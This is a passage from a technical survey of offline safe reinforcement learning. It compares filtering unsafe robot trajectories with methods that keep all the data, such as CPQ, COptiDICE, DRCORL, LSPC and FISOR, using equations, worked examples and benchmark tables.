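| PointGoal1 | 17.46 / 36.94 | 10.44 / 12.60 | 7.19 / 8.70 | yes |
| PointGoal2 | 14.97 / 76.58 | 7.09 / 21.36 | 6.17 / 20.78 | no |
| PointButton1 | 7.45 / 50.90 | 1.59 / 19.92 | −0.10 / 14.26 | no |
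| PointButton2 | 11.68 / 66.56 | 5.95 / 32.89 | 4.38 / 28.36 | no |
| CarButton1 | −3.11 / 43.41 | 2.10 / 22.33 | 0.99 / 14.61 | no |
| CarButton2 | −4.10 / 45.15 | −1.09 / 22.26 | −0.91 / 19.07 | no |
| PointCircle1 | 52.5 / 156.0 | 36.0 / 4.7 | 33.2 / 17.5 | no |
| PointCircle2 | 42.0 / 158.8 | 36.8 / 44.2 | 35.8 / 87.2 | no |

Certified Safety Curation is safe on twelve tasks, as many as BC-Safe, and needs far less labelling. Eight of those twelve tasks have no certificate, so the ranking and the cautious selection account for most of the safety. The certificate mainly indicates when designers can rely on the composition of their data.

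Some of these successes have little practical value. On PointButton1, the policy stayed within the budget but earned a reward of about zero. A policy that meets the budget on average can also exceed it in many episodes. Haroon and Fleming pooled all fifteen tasks and calculated upper limits, at 90% confidence, on the share of episodes that exceed the budget. These were 22.4% for their method, 24.3% for BC-Safe and 62.7% for BC-All. Filtering lowers the limit a lot, but it is still too high for a robot that must never hit an obstacle.

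### Retraining a stronger learner on the selection

The filter only changes the data, so the designers can use its output to train something better than a clone. The natural candidate is the Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs. Trained on all the data, it earned more reward than Haroon and Fleming's clones on the tasks where it was safe. But it exceeded the budget on all eight Goal and Button tasks, even with the target cost lowered to a fifth of the budget.

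They then retrained it on certified selections from the four tasks that had received a certificate, with three selections per task and three runs on each. All 36 runs stayed within the budget. It had already been safe on two of these tasks, so the evidence of improvement comes from the other two, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, where the cost fell from about 37 to 6.77 and 5.40, respectively. The reward also fell by more than 70% on both, from 26.06 to 7.46 on CarGoal1 and from 20.17 to 5.22 on PointGoal1. Plain cloning got slightly higher rewards on these tasks, at 8.54 and 7.47.

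The Constrained Decision Transformer also needs cleaner data than a clone does. When Haroon and Fleming relaxed $\alpha$ to 0.40, the clone was safe on 22 of 24 selections and the transformer on 14. On PointGoal1, the transformer incurred a cost of 41.53 when trained on the loosely filtered data, which was worse than its 36.77 without filtering. A clone roughly averages the recorded actions, so a majority of safe actions can outweigh the unsafe ones. The transformer is conditioned on a high reward, which leads it to imitate the unsafe trajectories that the filter missed.

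A policy that maximises a learned task value might well exploit the same trajectories, though Haroon and Fleming didn't retrain a Q-learning method on their selections. Removing every unsafe trajectory would prevent this, but the learned values would again be too high for actions missing from the data.

Filtering clearly did harm on DroneRun, one of five additional tasks with a budget of 10. BC-All earned a reward of 383 at a cost of 36.5. BC-Safe and Certified Safety Curation both cut the cost to zero, but their rewards fell to 160 and 42. The Constrained Decision Transformer, trained on the full dataset, earned 402 at a cost of 2.9. The unsafe trajectories evidently contained a lot of useful information about flying the drone.

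### Whole trajectories, segments and single steps

In Haroon and Fleming's experiments, removing only the unsafe segments worked far worse than removing whole unsafe trajectories. Removing segments keeps more data. For example, a robot that hits the obstacle after 60 steps may have driven well for the first 40, which a filter on whole trajectories would discard. But a clone trained on all the safe segments met the budget on only two of the fifteen tasks, compared with twelve for the clone trained on safe trajectories, although both used the true costs. On PointCircle1, the segment clone's cost was 179.7, higher than the 156.0 of the clone trained on unfiltered data.

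Another method keeps every step but changes how much each one counts in cloning. It uses a safety value to estimate each step's advantage $A$, which measures how much better or worse the step is than expected, and weights the step by $\exp(A/\beta)$. A smaller $\beta$ makes the weights more extreme. When the exact cost of each state replaced the learned value, the policy's cost was 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant, against a budget of 20. With exact discounted future costs, it was even higher, at 297 and 251.

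Haroon and Fleming attribute both failures to segment filters and step weights breaking up the sequence of actions needed to avoid a hazard. They prove a version of this for an artificial corridor where the agent chooses a safe or a risky action at every step, and a single risky action exceeds the budget. Suppose an expert who always acts safely made 20% of the recordings, and the safe action has a 70% chance at each step of the others. The safe action then makes up 76% of the data at every step, and a clone that matches these frequencies completes ten steps safely only 6% of the time.

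If cloning weights each safe step 20 times as heavily as a risky one, the cloned policy completes ten steps safely about 85% of the time, but over 1,000 steps it will almost certainly take the risky action at least once. A policy cloned only from trajectories without violations never takes that action.

A limited weight fails over a long episode, but in the corridor, deleting every risky step would work just as well as deleting whole trajectories. This proof therefore doesn't establish that whole trajectories must be excluded.

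The explanation for segments is probably simpler. Collisions result from earlier steps that carry no safety penalty. If the designers cut a crash recording into segments and drop only the one with the collision, they keep the one in which the robot drives straight at the obstacle, and a policy cloned from the remaining data will learn to do the same.

Weighting single steps failed with the exact values, but with the value learned from clips it met the budget on seven of the nine tasks in this analysis. It often gave up most of the reward, however. On HalfCheetah, it earned 544, compared with BC-All's 2596. Haroon and Fleming think the learned value did better than exact costs because it also assigns low values to states near a violation.

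Another variant used a value fitted to the full cost labels to compare alternative actions in each state. It met the budget on five of the nine tasks, sometimes with excellent rewards. On CarGoal1, its reward was 17.28 at a cost of 18.98, while BC-Safe's reward was 10.12. On PointGoal1, a smaller $\beta$ gave a reward of 10.80 at a cost of 16.40, similar to BC-Safe. However, no tested version of the weighting met the budget on CarGoal2 or PointGoal2. Selecting whole trajectories seems the safer default for cloning, but a good estimate of action values can sometimes make better use of the data.

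### Unsafe clips in the selector

Certified Safety Curation keeps most unsafe trajectories away from the policy but uses them to learn the safety value, so it does not really learn from safe data alone. At most 52% of the trajectories in any of these datasets are safe, so the quarter with the highest cost, which supplies half of the clips, contains only unsafe trajectories. LS3 divides its data similarly, training its constraint classifier on collisions, but it uses that classifier for planning, while Certified Safety Curation uses its value only to choose training data.

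If the designers had deleted the unsafe trajectories beforehand, the network would have had much less to learn from. Under a hard constraint, it would have had nothing to learn from, because every clip would have a cost of zero and every comparison would be a tie. Haroon and Fleming also trained a classifier on the 200 yes-or-no labels alone, and cloning the data it selected was safe on eleven tasks. But that classifier needs unsafe examples too. BC-Safe can skip learning what is unsafe only because something else has already identified every unsafe trajectory.

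The safety value contains useful information about danger. On all nine tasks that Haroon and Fleming examined, it was two to four standard deviations lower in states just before a violation than in states far from one. But the cloned policy doesn't use this information after training, so it has no estimate of danger if it reaches an unfamiliar state.

### OASIS

A filter can only keep recorded behaviour, so if every fast trip in the dataset clips an obstacle, only slow detours remain. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) calls a dataset "tempting" if the policy behind it earns more reward than the best safe policy, and "conservative" if that policy earns less reward at lower cost. Offline methods that stay close to the data tend to inherit whichever fault the dataset has. Removing the unsafe trajectories from a tempting dataset may well leave a conservative one.

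Yao and colleagues first tried giving more weight to trajectories with high reward and low cost. This worked when the dataset covered the whole range of behaviour, but not on a tempting dataset, where such trajectories were missing. OASIS generates the missing trajectories with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. The model trains on short segments of all the trajectories, safe and unsafe, along with each segment's reward and cost.

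OASIS generates new data by giving its diffusion model a recorded state, a high target reward and a target cost within the budget. The model produces a sequence of states, and a second model infers the action that would lead from each state to the next. Two more models estimate the rewards and costs. OASIS could, for example, combine the quick start of a trip that ended in a collision with the collision-free finish of a slower one. A constrained Q-learning method then trains on the generated data, so it learns its value functions mainly from low-cost behaviour.

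Yao and colleagues report that OASIS outperformed established methods on both safety and reward. Like Certified Safety Curation, it keeps unsafe recordings from the final learner but uses them earlier, since they help train the diffusion model and the models that infer actions and costs. Errors in those models can be dangerous. If the diffusion model generates a path through the obstacle and the cost model fails to detect the collision, the learner receives that path labelled as safe.

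Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the generated data can differ from the behaviour of the best safe policy. The bound depends on how accurately the models reproduce that policy's states and actions, and the designers can't measure this accuracy without already knowing the policy.

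## Keeping all the data and learning a separate cost value

A constrained learner can also use the unsafe trajectories directly, without filtering them or generating new data. If the robot speeds across the room and clips the obstacle at step 60, the first 59 steps are still accurate data about how the robot moves and what reward it earns. The collision is accurate data too, since that action in that state did stop the robot and incur a cost. On this view, the designers should keep every recording for learning the task value, train a second value function to estimate cost, and let the policy weigh one against the other.

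Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-Learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rejected filtering because it would also remove transitions with high reward. Suppose that in one recording the agent takes a fast route to the obstacle's corner and then clips it, while in another it approaches slowly and rounds the corner cleanly. Q-learning can combine the fast approach with the clean turn, which researchers call stitching. Deleting the first recording would leave only the slow approach.

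### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The usual way to combine the two values is to turn the budget into a price. Writing $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ for the expected reward and cost from the starting states, the constrained problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi - \kappa).$$

This expression is the Lagrangian, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that the policy must gain to justify one more unit of cost. The budget $\kappa$ is the same for every action, so in a given state the policy simply prefers the action with the highest $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the price. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses a typical rule for the second step:

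$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha_\lambda (C - \kappa)\big),$$

where $C$ is the cost of the latest episode and $\alpha_\lambda$ is a learning rate. The price rises while the policy overspends and falls while it underspends.

Suppose the robot can either cut the obstacle's corner, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or go around it, for a reward of 7 and a cost of 1. The budget is 2 and the learning rate is 0.6.

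| Round | $\lambda$ | Cut the corner: $10-4\lambda$ | Go round: $7-\lambda$ | Choice | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 | cut | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 5.8 | go round | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 | cut | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.2 | go round | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 5.8 | go round | 0.6 |

In the first round, $\lambda$ is 0, so cost doesn't affect the score and the robot cuts the corner. This exceeds the cost budget by 2, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and going round now has the higher score. The task value is unchanged and still correctly gives cutting the corner a reward of 10.

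In the example, $\lambda$ never settles. From the third round on, it cycles through 0.6, 1.8 and 1.2, and the robot cuts the corner every third time. Its average cost is then 2, which is the best it can do under a budget on average cost, but if training stops at the wrong round, the designers get a policy that always cuts the corner. Smaller steps reduce the swings but don't remove their cause. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the objective. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so its exact minimiser is zero when the policy is under budget and the largest allowed value when it is over, even if the cost estimates are perfect. The paper proposes adding a quadratic term that makes $\lambda$ respond gradually. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering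 that estimates disturbances in the cost and compensates for them, which reduced the oscillation in simulated environments. Lagrangian methods can also be sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, according to Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*. This is a problem offline, because the designers can't test a setting by running the robot.

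### Errors in the cost value

An online learner can count its violations before it changes $\lambda$. An offline learner has to get that number from the cost value, so the cost value's absolute size matters. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding the same error to every reward estimate leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas the learner compares its cost estimate with a fixed budget. If the cost value gave 1.9 for cutting the corner when the truth is 4, $\lambda$ would stay at zero and the robot would cut the corner every time. If it gave 3 for going round, neither action would meet the budget and $\lambda$ would rise without limit. Reward errors can still change the best policy when they differ between actions, as errors on out-of-distribution actions generally do.

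Underestimating cost is the more likely error. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* that the minimum of several noisy cost estimates tends to lie below the true minimum, just as the maximum of noisy reward estimates tends to be too high.

Xu and colleagues argue that the obvious defence, keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour, can conflict with the budget. Suppose half of the recorded actions in a state are safe and half are unsafe, and the learner limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the behaviour policy, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to 0.1. The policy can then raise the share of safe actions from 50% to only about 72%. It would need a limit of 0.69 to choose the safe action every time. Filtering has the advantage of removing this conflict, but Xu and colleagues wanted to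 remove it without losing the unsafe data.

### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) treats actions that the data do not support as if they were unsafe, so a single test on the cost value can exclude both unsafe and unsupported actions.

First, CPQ trains the cost value on all the data while pushing up its estimates for out-of-distribution actions:

$$\min_{Q_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q_c - \mathcal T^\pi Q_c)^2\big] \;-\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\, a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

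The first term is ordinary temporal-difference learning, where $\mathcal T^\pi Q_c$ is the recorded cost plus the discounted estimate for the policy's next action. The second term raises the cost estimates for actions drawn from $\nu$, a distribution over unsupported actions. To find these actions, CPQ trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action into a short random code and reconstructs it. Recorded actions get codes close to a standard normal distribution. CPQ samples several actions from the current policy and flags those whose codes are too far from that distribution. It adjusts the weight $\alpha$ automatically until the flagged actions have an average cost value of at least 1.5 times the budget.

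Xu and colleagues could not just mirror Conservative Q-Learning by raising the cost of every action the policy prefers, because this would also penalise well-supported actions, which the policy should increasingly choose as training goes on.

Next, CPQ trains the task value with a modified target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb 1\big(Q_c(s',a') \le \kappa\big)\, Q_r(s',a')\Big].$$

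The indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the estimated cost of the next action is within the budget and 0 otherwise. When the robot is about to reach the corner, the target includes the value of turning aside but replaces the value of driving on with zero. CPQ applies the same test when it improves the policy, which it trains to maximise $\mathbb 1(Q_c \le \kappa)\,Q_r$.

CPQ therefore excludes unsafe actions from the reward backup but keeps every recording in the data. Every step of a crash still trains both the cost value and the task value of the action the robot took, so the fast approach to the corner keeps the credit it deserves. CPQ blocks only the value of continuing into the crash from reaching earlier states. LS3 drops whole recordings from the task value based on which controller produced them, whereas CPQ excludes actions based on their estimated cost, which doesn't require knowing why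 a violation happened.

Replacing a value with zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. With LS3's reward of −1 per step, zero would be the best possible value, and CPQ would favour the actions it judged unsafe. CPQ's test compares the expected future cost with the whole budget, regardless of the cost already incurred in the episode. Under a budget of 30, a robot that has already incurred a cost of 25 may still choose an action with an expected future cost of 29. At the start of an episode, the test is stricter than the constraint. In the example with a budget of 2, CPQ would never cut the corner, so it would earn 7, while the best mixture earns 8.

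Xu and colleagues also prove that a large enough $\alpha$ raises the cost of out-of-distribution actions above the budget, and that the learned policy stays within the budget. The first result holds only if the behaviour policy gives the flagged actions nonzero probability, so it covers rare actions but not those that never appear in the data. The second holds only for the estimated cost, not the true cost. The accompanying bound on lost reward contains the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is nearly four million at $\gamma = 0.99$.

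### CPQ's experiments and the distortion of its cost value

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The cost was the torque the robot applied to its joints, a proxy for motor wear, and the budget was 30. Each dataset had two million steps, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward.

CPQ earned more reward within the budget than two Lagrangian versions of existing offline methods, BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian. BEAR-Lagrangian needs one multiplier for the budget and another for closeness to the data, and the two rose alternately until the reward had little influence. CPQ also beat a clone of the safe policy, so it gained something from the unsafe half of the data.

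However, this dataset suits CPQ. It mixes only two policies, and the unsafe one has the high rewards. Torque also accumulates at every step, which provides far more information for learning the cost value than rare collisions would.

CPQ's cost sometimes fell well below the budget, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the detector flagging actions that the data do support. They call the cost value "distorted" because the inflated estimates also raise the values of recorded actions near the edge of the data. The policy did not learn well when they used this cost value in a Lagrangian, so CPQ uses only whether it is above or below the budget, not its size.

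That protects CPQ only partly, because bootstrapping passes inflated cost values back to earlier actions. Suppose the budget is 30 and a recorded action leads to a state from which the recorded route costs 10. If the current policy chooses flagged actions there two-thirds of the time, and these have a cost value of 45, the estimate for the earlier action is about 33. CPQ then classifies a harmless recorded action as unsafe and drops its value from the reward backup. If this happens in enough states, little remains to train the task value, and the policy may not learn to move.

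Later tests fit this account. Guo and colleagues describe CPQ as highly conservative and say that it often meets the budget by giving up reward. Koirala and colleagues report that its average normalised reward on nine driving tasks was −0.06, slightly worse than the least successful recorded trajectory. Its cost was only 0.06 because the car achieved almost nothing. But CPQ can also be unsafe. On CarButton2, where a simulated car must press buttons among hazards, its cost was over 12 times the budget. Excessive caution can't explain that, so the cost value must also have underestimated real danger.

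### COptiDICE

*COptiDICE* (2022) keeps all the data but changes how much each recorded step counts. It extends an unconstrained method, OptiDICE, which *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives in full. Let $d_{\mathcal D}(s,a)$ be the share of the dataset in which the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $d(s,a)$ the share of time that a new policy would spend doing the same, with later steps discounted. OptiDICE looks for the ratio $w = d/d_{\mathcal D}$ that solves

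$$\max_{w\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_{d_{\mathcal D}}\big[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d_{\mathcal D}}\big[f(w(s,a))\big],$$

where $f$ penalises weights that stray far from 1. A further condition ensures that some policy could actually produce the reweighted behaviour: the weight flowing into each state has to match the weight flowing out. COptiDICE adds a limit on the weighted cost, $\mathbb{E}_{d_{\mathcal D}}[w\,c]$. It then clones the data with each step weighted by $w$.

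Filtering is a crude version of this that gives zero weight to every step of an unsafe trajectory. COptiDICE can give a high weight to the fast approach and almost none to the collision that followed, if another recording contains a safe way to continue. It can't put weight on an action that never appears in the data, so it needs no separate detector for unsupported actions. Its results have been uneven. In tests by Guo and colleagues with a budget of 10, it exceeded the budget on three of four tasks, by a factor of 11 in the worst case.

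### Several budgets from one dataset

Whether a demonstration is safe depends on the cost budget, which can change. Lin and colleagues give the examples of an advertising system in which each customer sets a spending limit as the system runs, and a car that must adapt its speed to road conditions. If designers keep only demonstrations that cost at most 20 and the budget later rises to 40, the policy has not been trained on any that use the extra allowance. If the budget falls to 10, some of its training examples become unsafe. Koirala and colleagues note that BC-Safe must therefore be retrained on newly filtered data when the budget changes.

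This argument supports methods that train once on all the data and take the budget as an input much better than it supports Lagrangian methods, which also need retraining when the budget changes. The Lagrangian multiplier depends on the budget, and Liu and colleagues warn that changing the budget during training can cause instability. CPQ's reward backup also depends on the budget. Designers who keep the original recordings can filter them again for a new budget, so filtering takes extra training time but loses no information.

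The Constrained Decision Transformer from Liu and colleagues is one such method, and it needs neither a multiplier nor a cost value. Like Boundary-to-Region, it predicts each action from the recent states and actions together with the reward and cost still to come. As *CORMA* (2026) sets out, the designers start it with a reward target $R_1$ and a cost target $C_1$ equal to the budget, and after each step the program subtracts what the robot has just received:

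$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t, \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t - c_t.$$

In training, a trajectory with a cost of 30 is labelled 30, so it is a correct example of high-cost behaviour. The same network can then be used with any cost budget within the range of the data.

However, the designers have to request a reward and cost that can be achieved together. If no safe trajectory earns more than 12, the network has no example to follow when asked for a reward of 20 at a cost of 5, and it may exceed the cost target to reach the reward target. Liu and colleagues found that adding a cost target to an existing sequence model could hardly ensure safety, so they made the policy random, encouraged it to keep some variety, and augmented the data. Koirala and colleagues still found frequent violations, especially under small budgets, and results from retraining the model on filtered data suggest that unsafe examples were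 part of the problem.

Liu and colleagues also offer a simple measure of how much a filter might remove. They subtract the best reward among trajectories at or over the budget from the best reward among those within it. If the best safe trajectory earns 12 and the best unsafe one earns 20, the difference is −8, and a learner trained only to maximize reward will probably break the constraint. If the difference is positive, the best trajectory is already safe, so filtering should sacrifice little reward, though ordinary offline reinforcement learning may do well without it. A single lucky trajectory can distort this measure.

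Lin and colleagues reach the same flexibility by planning. Their method, TREBI, trains a diffusion model to generate trajectories like those in the full dataset. For a budget $b$, they prove that the best distribution over trajectories, among those close enough to the data, is

$$q_b(\tau) \propto \begin{cases} p_\beta(\tau)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha R(\tau)\big) & \text{if } C(\tau)\le b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

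where $p_\beta$ describes the recorded behaviour and $\alpha$ controls the preference for reward. When the robot is in use, TREBI steers the diffusion model towards this distribution, and the designers can change $b$ at any moment. The constraint applies to every trajectory and not just to the average.

This filter removes unsafe trajectories as strictly as BC-Safe does, but it acts on the model's output after training. For any single budget, the formula depends only on trajectories within that budget, so a perfect model trained on those trajectories alone would give the same answer. The unsafe trajectories are useful because they may be safe under a different budget, or because they help an imperfect model learn how the robot moves. The proof also requires that enough of the recorded behaviour be safe. If the allowed divergence from the data is 3, at least $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of the recorded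 behaviour must be within the budget. The result is exact only where the dynamics are deterministic.

### DRCORL

Recent methods keep the separate cost value but try to make it less fragile. Guo and colleagues' method, DRCORL, first trains a diffusion model to imitate all the recorded behaviour. It then trains a much simpler policy, using the diffusion model to penalise actions unlike the data. The robot runs only the simple policy, which is fast.

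To guard against underestimated costs, DRCORL trains several cost value functions and uses

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}} = \bar Q_c + k \cdot \text{Std}(Q_c),$$

the average of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the estimates average 9 with a standard deviation of 2 and $k$ is 1, DRCORL treats the cost as 11 and considers a budget of 10 broken. Where the data are thin, the estimates tend to disagree and the bound rises.

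DRCORL also does not use a multiplier in its main version. When the estimated cost is clearly below the budget, it updates the policy only to increase reward. When the cost is clearly above the budget, it updates the policy only to reduce cost. In a band around the budget, it computes both updates and checks whether they conflict. If they do, it removes from each the part that works against the other and averages the results. Suppose the reward update is (2, 0) and the cost update is (−1, 1). Removing the conflict changes them to (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 1), improves both objectives for a small enough step. The policy can therefore change gradually near the budget, where a multiplier tends to oscillate.

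Guo and colleagues compared DRCORL with older methods on four robots with speed limits and a cost budget of 10. Each cell gives normalised reward and cost, and costs below 1 count as safe.

| Task | BCQ-Lagrangian | CPQ | COptiDICE | Constrained Decision Transformer | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 / 8.40 | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 11.41 | 0.91 / 6.04 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.06 / 63.94 | 0.71 / 14.7 | 0.61 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 3.65 | 0.86 / 0.00 |
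| Hopper | 0.81 / 14.92 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 7.84 | 0.21 / 1.12 | 0.68 / 0.79 |
| Walker2d | 0.80 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.96 | 0.12 / 2.34 | 0.73 / 1.95 | 0.74 / 0.30 |

DRCORL is the only method in the table that is safe on all four tasks, and it gives up fairly little reward. But four tasks are few, and Guo and colleagues ran the Constrained Decision Transformer with default settings. The Constrained Decision Transformer was safe on all four of these robots in the tests by Koirala and colleagues, which used the larger DSRL budgets. Guo and colleagues' tight budget probably explains much of the difference. DRCORL's safety bound also helps little with dangerous data, because it guarantees a cost not much above that of the recorded behaviour, which may itself be far over budget.

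### How these methods compare with filtering

LSPC, a method by Koirala and colleagues, is a tougher test of whether keeping all the data helps. It learns the task value and the cost value with implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of the better recorded actions without evaluating unrecorded ones. It skews the cost estimate upwards to avoid underestimates. LSPC then trains a variational autoencoder to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a low cost value. A second network picks the codes that the autoencoder turns into high-reward actions. This network may only use codes near the centre of the distribution, so it chooses among typical safe actions.

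Koirala and colleagues tested LSPC on 28 DSRL tasks, averaging over three budgets.

| Suite | BC-Safe (reward / cost) | Constrained Decision Transformer (reward / cost) | CPQ (reward / cost) | LSPC (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.80 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 0.72 / 0.29 |
| SafetyGymnasium, 11 tasks | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.19 / 3.48 | 0.40 / 0.27 |
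| BulletSafetyGym, 8 tasks | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.33 / 1.12 | 0.54 / 0.20 |
| Tasks within budget | 24 | 18 | 17 | 28 |

The older methods do worse than behavior cloning on only the safe trajectories, which is safe on 24 tasks. CPQ is safe on 17 and the Constrained Decision Transformer on 18. The early case for keeping all the data rested on CPQ beating behavior cloning on three robots, and it has not held up across a broader set of tasks.

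LSPC is safe on all 28, so a separate cost value can work well. It is less clear whether the unsafe data are the reason. Outside the driving tasks, LSPC earns only 0.02 more reward than BC-Safe on average, though at much lower cost. On the driving tasks it earns four times as much reward, but Boundary-to-Region, which filters its data, also earned 0.72 there and beat LSPC on BulletSafetyGym with 0.62. These results come from two papers, but both report the same BC-Safe scores on these suites, so the comparison is probably fair. Using a better learner seems to matter more than whether unsafe trajectories are kept, at least when budgets are well above zero and safe data are plentiful. The unsafe data may help lower cost, since LSPC has lower cost than Boundary-to-Region on both suites (0.29 against 0.62 and 0.20 against 0.50).

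LSPC also doesn't use the budget in training. It prioritises low cost over reward, so one policy serves every budget, but it can't take advantage of a larger budget. *LexiSafe* (2026) makes this ordering explicit. It learns both values from the same offline data, again with implicit Q-learning, and begins with a phase that only minimises cost.

### Cost labels at every step

All of these methods need the cost of each recorded step, whereas a filter only needs to know whether each episode was safe. Temporal-difference learning of a cost value, for example, depends on when in the episode the cost arose. That is easy to determine for a collision that ends the recording, but harder when the data records only a total cost of 30 for 1,000 steps of driving too fast.

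Designers without cost labels for each step can infer them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers a cost function from preferences and uses it to train the cost value. The policy then improves by increasing $A_r - \lambda A_c$, the reward advantage minus the cost advantage weighted by $\lambda$, just as it would with true labels. *OSIL* (2026) infers costs from trajectories marked as undesirable and uses the resulting cost value to steer a cloned policy away from risky actions. Errors in the inferred costs carry over into the cost value, and through it into the multiplier or the weight on safety, with no recorded labels to correct them. Both approaches also need examples of unsafe behaviour to infer the costs, which gives designers without step labels even more reason to keep their unsafe recordings.

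## Using unsafe data to find states from which violation is unavoidable

A cost label records only whether a state violates a constraint now, so it can miss states from which a violation is unavoidable. Suppose a cart is 1.5 m from a wall and rolling towards it at 2 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 m/s². Stopping from a speed of $v$ takes $v^2/2$ metres, which here is 2 m. The cart's cost is zero because it hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is infeasible because it will hit the wall at 1 m/s even with the brakes fully on. LS3's constraint classifier would label this state collision-free, so the planner would have to look far enough ahead to predict the collision while the cart could still stop.

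The feasible set contains every state from which some policy can avoid violations forever. For the cart, these are the states where the distance $d$ from the wall is greater than $v^2/2$. Designers can derive this rule if they know how hard the cart can brake, but for a robot with unknown dynamics, they have to estimate the set from recordings.

### The feasibility value

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, take their definition from reachability analysis, a part of control theory. Let $h(s)$ be positive if state $s$ violates the constraint, and zero or negative if it doesn't. The feasibility value is

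$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t\ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

the worst future violation under the policy that keeps this worst violation as small as possible. A state is feasible if the value is zero or less. To see this with the cart, replace the wall with a painted line and let $h$ be the distance by which the cart has passed it. From 1.5 m away at 2 m/s, full braking still carries the cart half a metre over the line, so the value is 0.5. From 3 m away it can stop a metre short, so the value is −1.

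A cost value can't fall below zero, so a perfectly safe state has a value of exactly zero, and a small error by the network makes it look unsafe. The feasibility value leaves room for error on both sides of the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

The corresponding Bellman update is

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}, \qquad V_h(s') = \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a').$$

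The maximum carries a later violation back to the step before it. The minimum gives each state the value of its safest action. The discount makes repeated updates converge to a single answer, which approaches the true feasibility value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### Tracing one crash backwards

In one recording, with a step every half second, the cart coasts from 3.5 m to 2.5 m and then to 1.5 m, brakes fully for two steps, and hits the wall. In a second recording, the cart starts from the same place but brakes at 2.5 m and stops half a metre short of the wall. We set $h$ to 1 at the wall and −1 everywhere else, and ignore the discount.

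| State on the crash recording | Action recorded there | Value from the crash alone | Value from both recordings | Value from the safe stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m away, 2 m/s | coast | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2.5 m away, 2 m/s | coast | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.5 m away, 2 m/s | brake | 1 | 1 | no data |
| 0.625 m away, 1.5 m/s | brake | 1 | 1 | no data |
| at the wall, 1 m/s | none | 1 | 1 | no data |

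The update works from the bottom of the table upwards. Braking at 0.625 m leads to the wall, so its value is $\max\{-1, 1\} = 1$. Braking at 1.5 m and coasting at 2.5 m and 3.5 m also get 1 by the same calculation. From the crash alone, all four earlier states look infeasible, although the cart could have stopped from 3.5 m and 2.5 m. Adding the safe stop corrects this. At 2.5 m, braking now has a value of −1 and coasting has 1, so the state is feasible but coasting there is not safe. The estimated boundary lies between 1.5 m and 2.5 m, and the true one is at 2 m.

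If the designers delete the crash, every recorded $h$ is −1 and the update can only produce −1, so nothing in the data marks the cart as infeasible at 1.5 m. The same is true of any dataset without a recorded violation, unless the designers generate artificial violations, as the method PROCO does. Filtering with a budget above zero would leave some violations in the data, which would preserve some of the information needed to identify infeasible states.

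### FISOR

Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR, learns the feasibility value from all the recordings, safe and unsafe. To exclude out-of-distribution actions from the minimum, it fits $V_h$ with an asymmetric squared error, which counts nine times as much when $V_h$ is above the value of a recorded action as when it is below. This pulls $V_h$ towards the values of the safest actions in the data without evaluating any others. FISOR learns the task value separately with implicit Q-learning, also from all the data.

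The policy then clones the recorded actions with the weights

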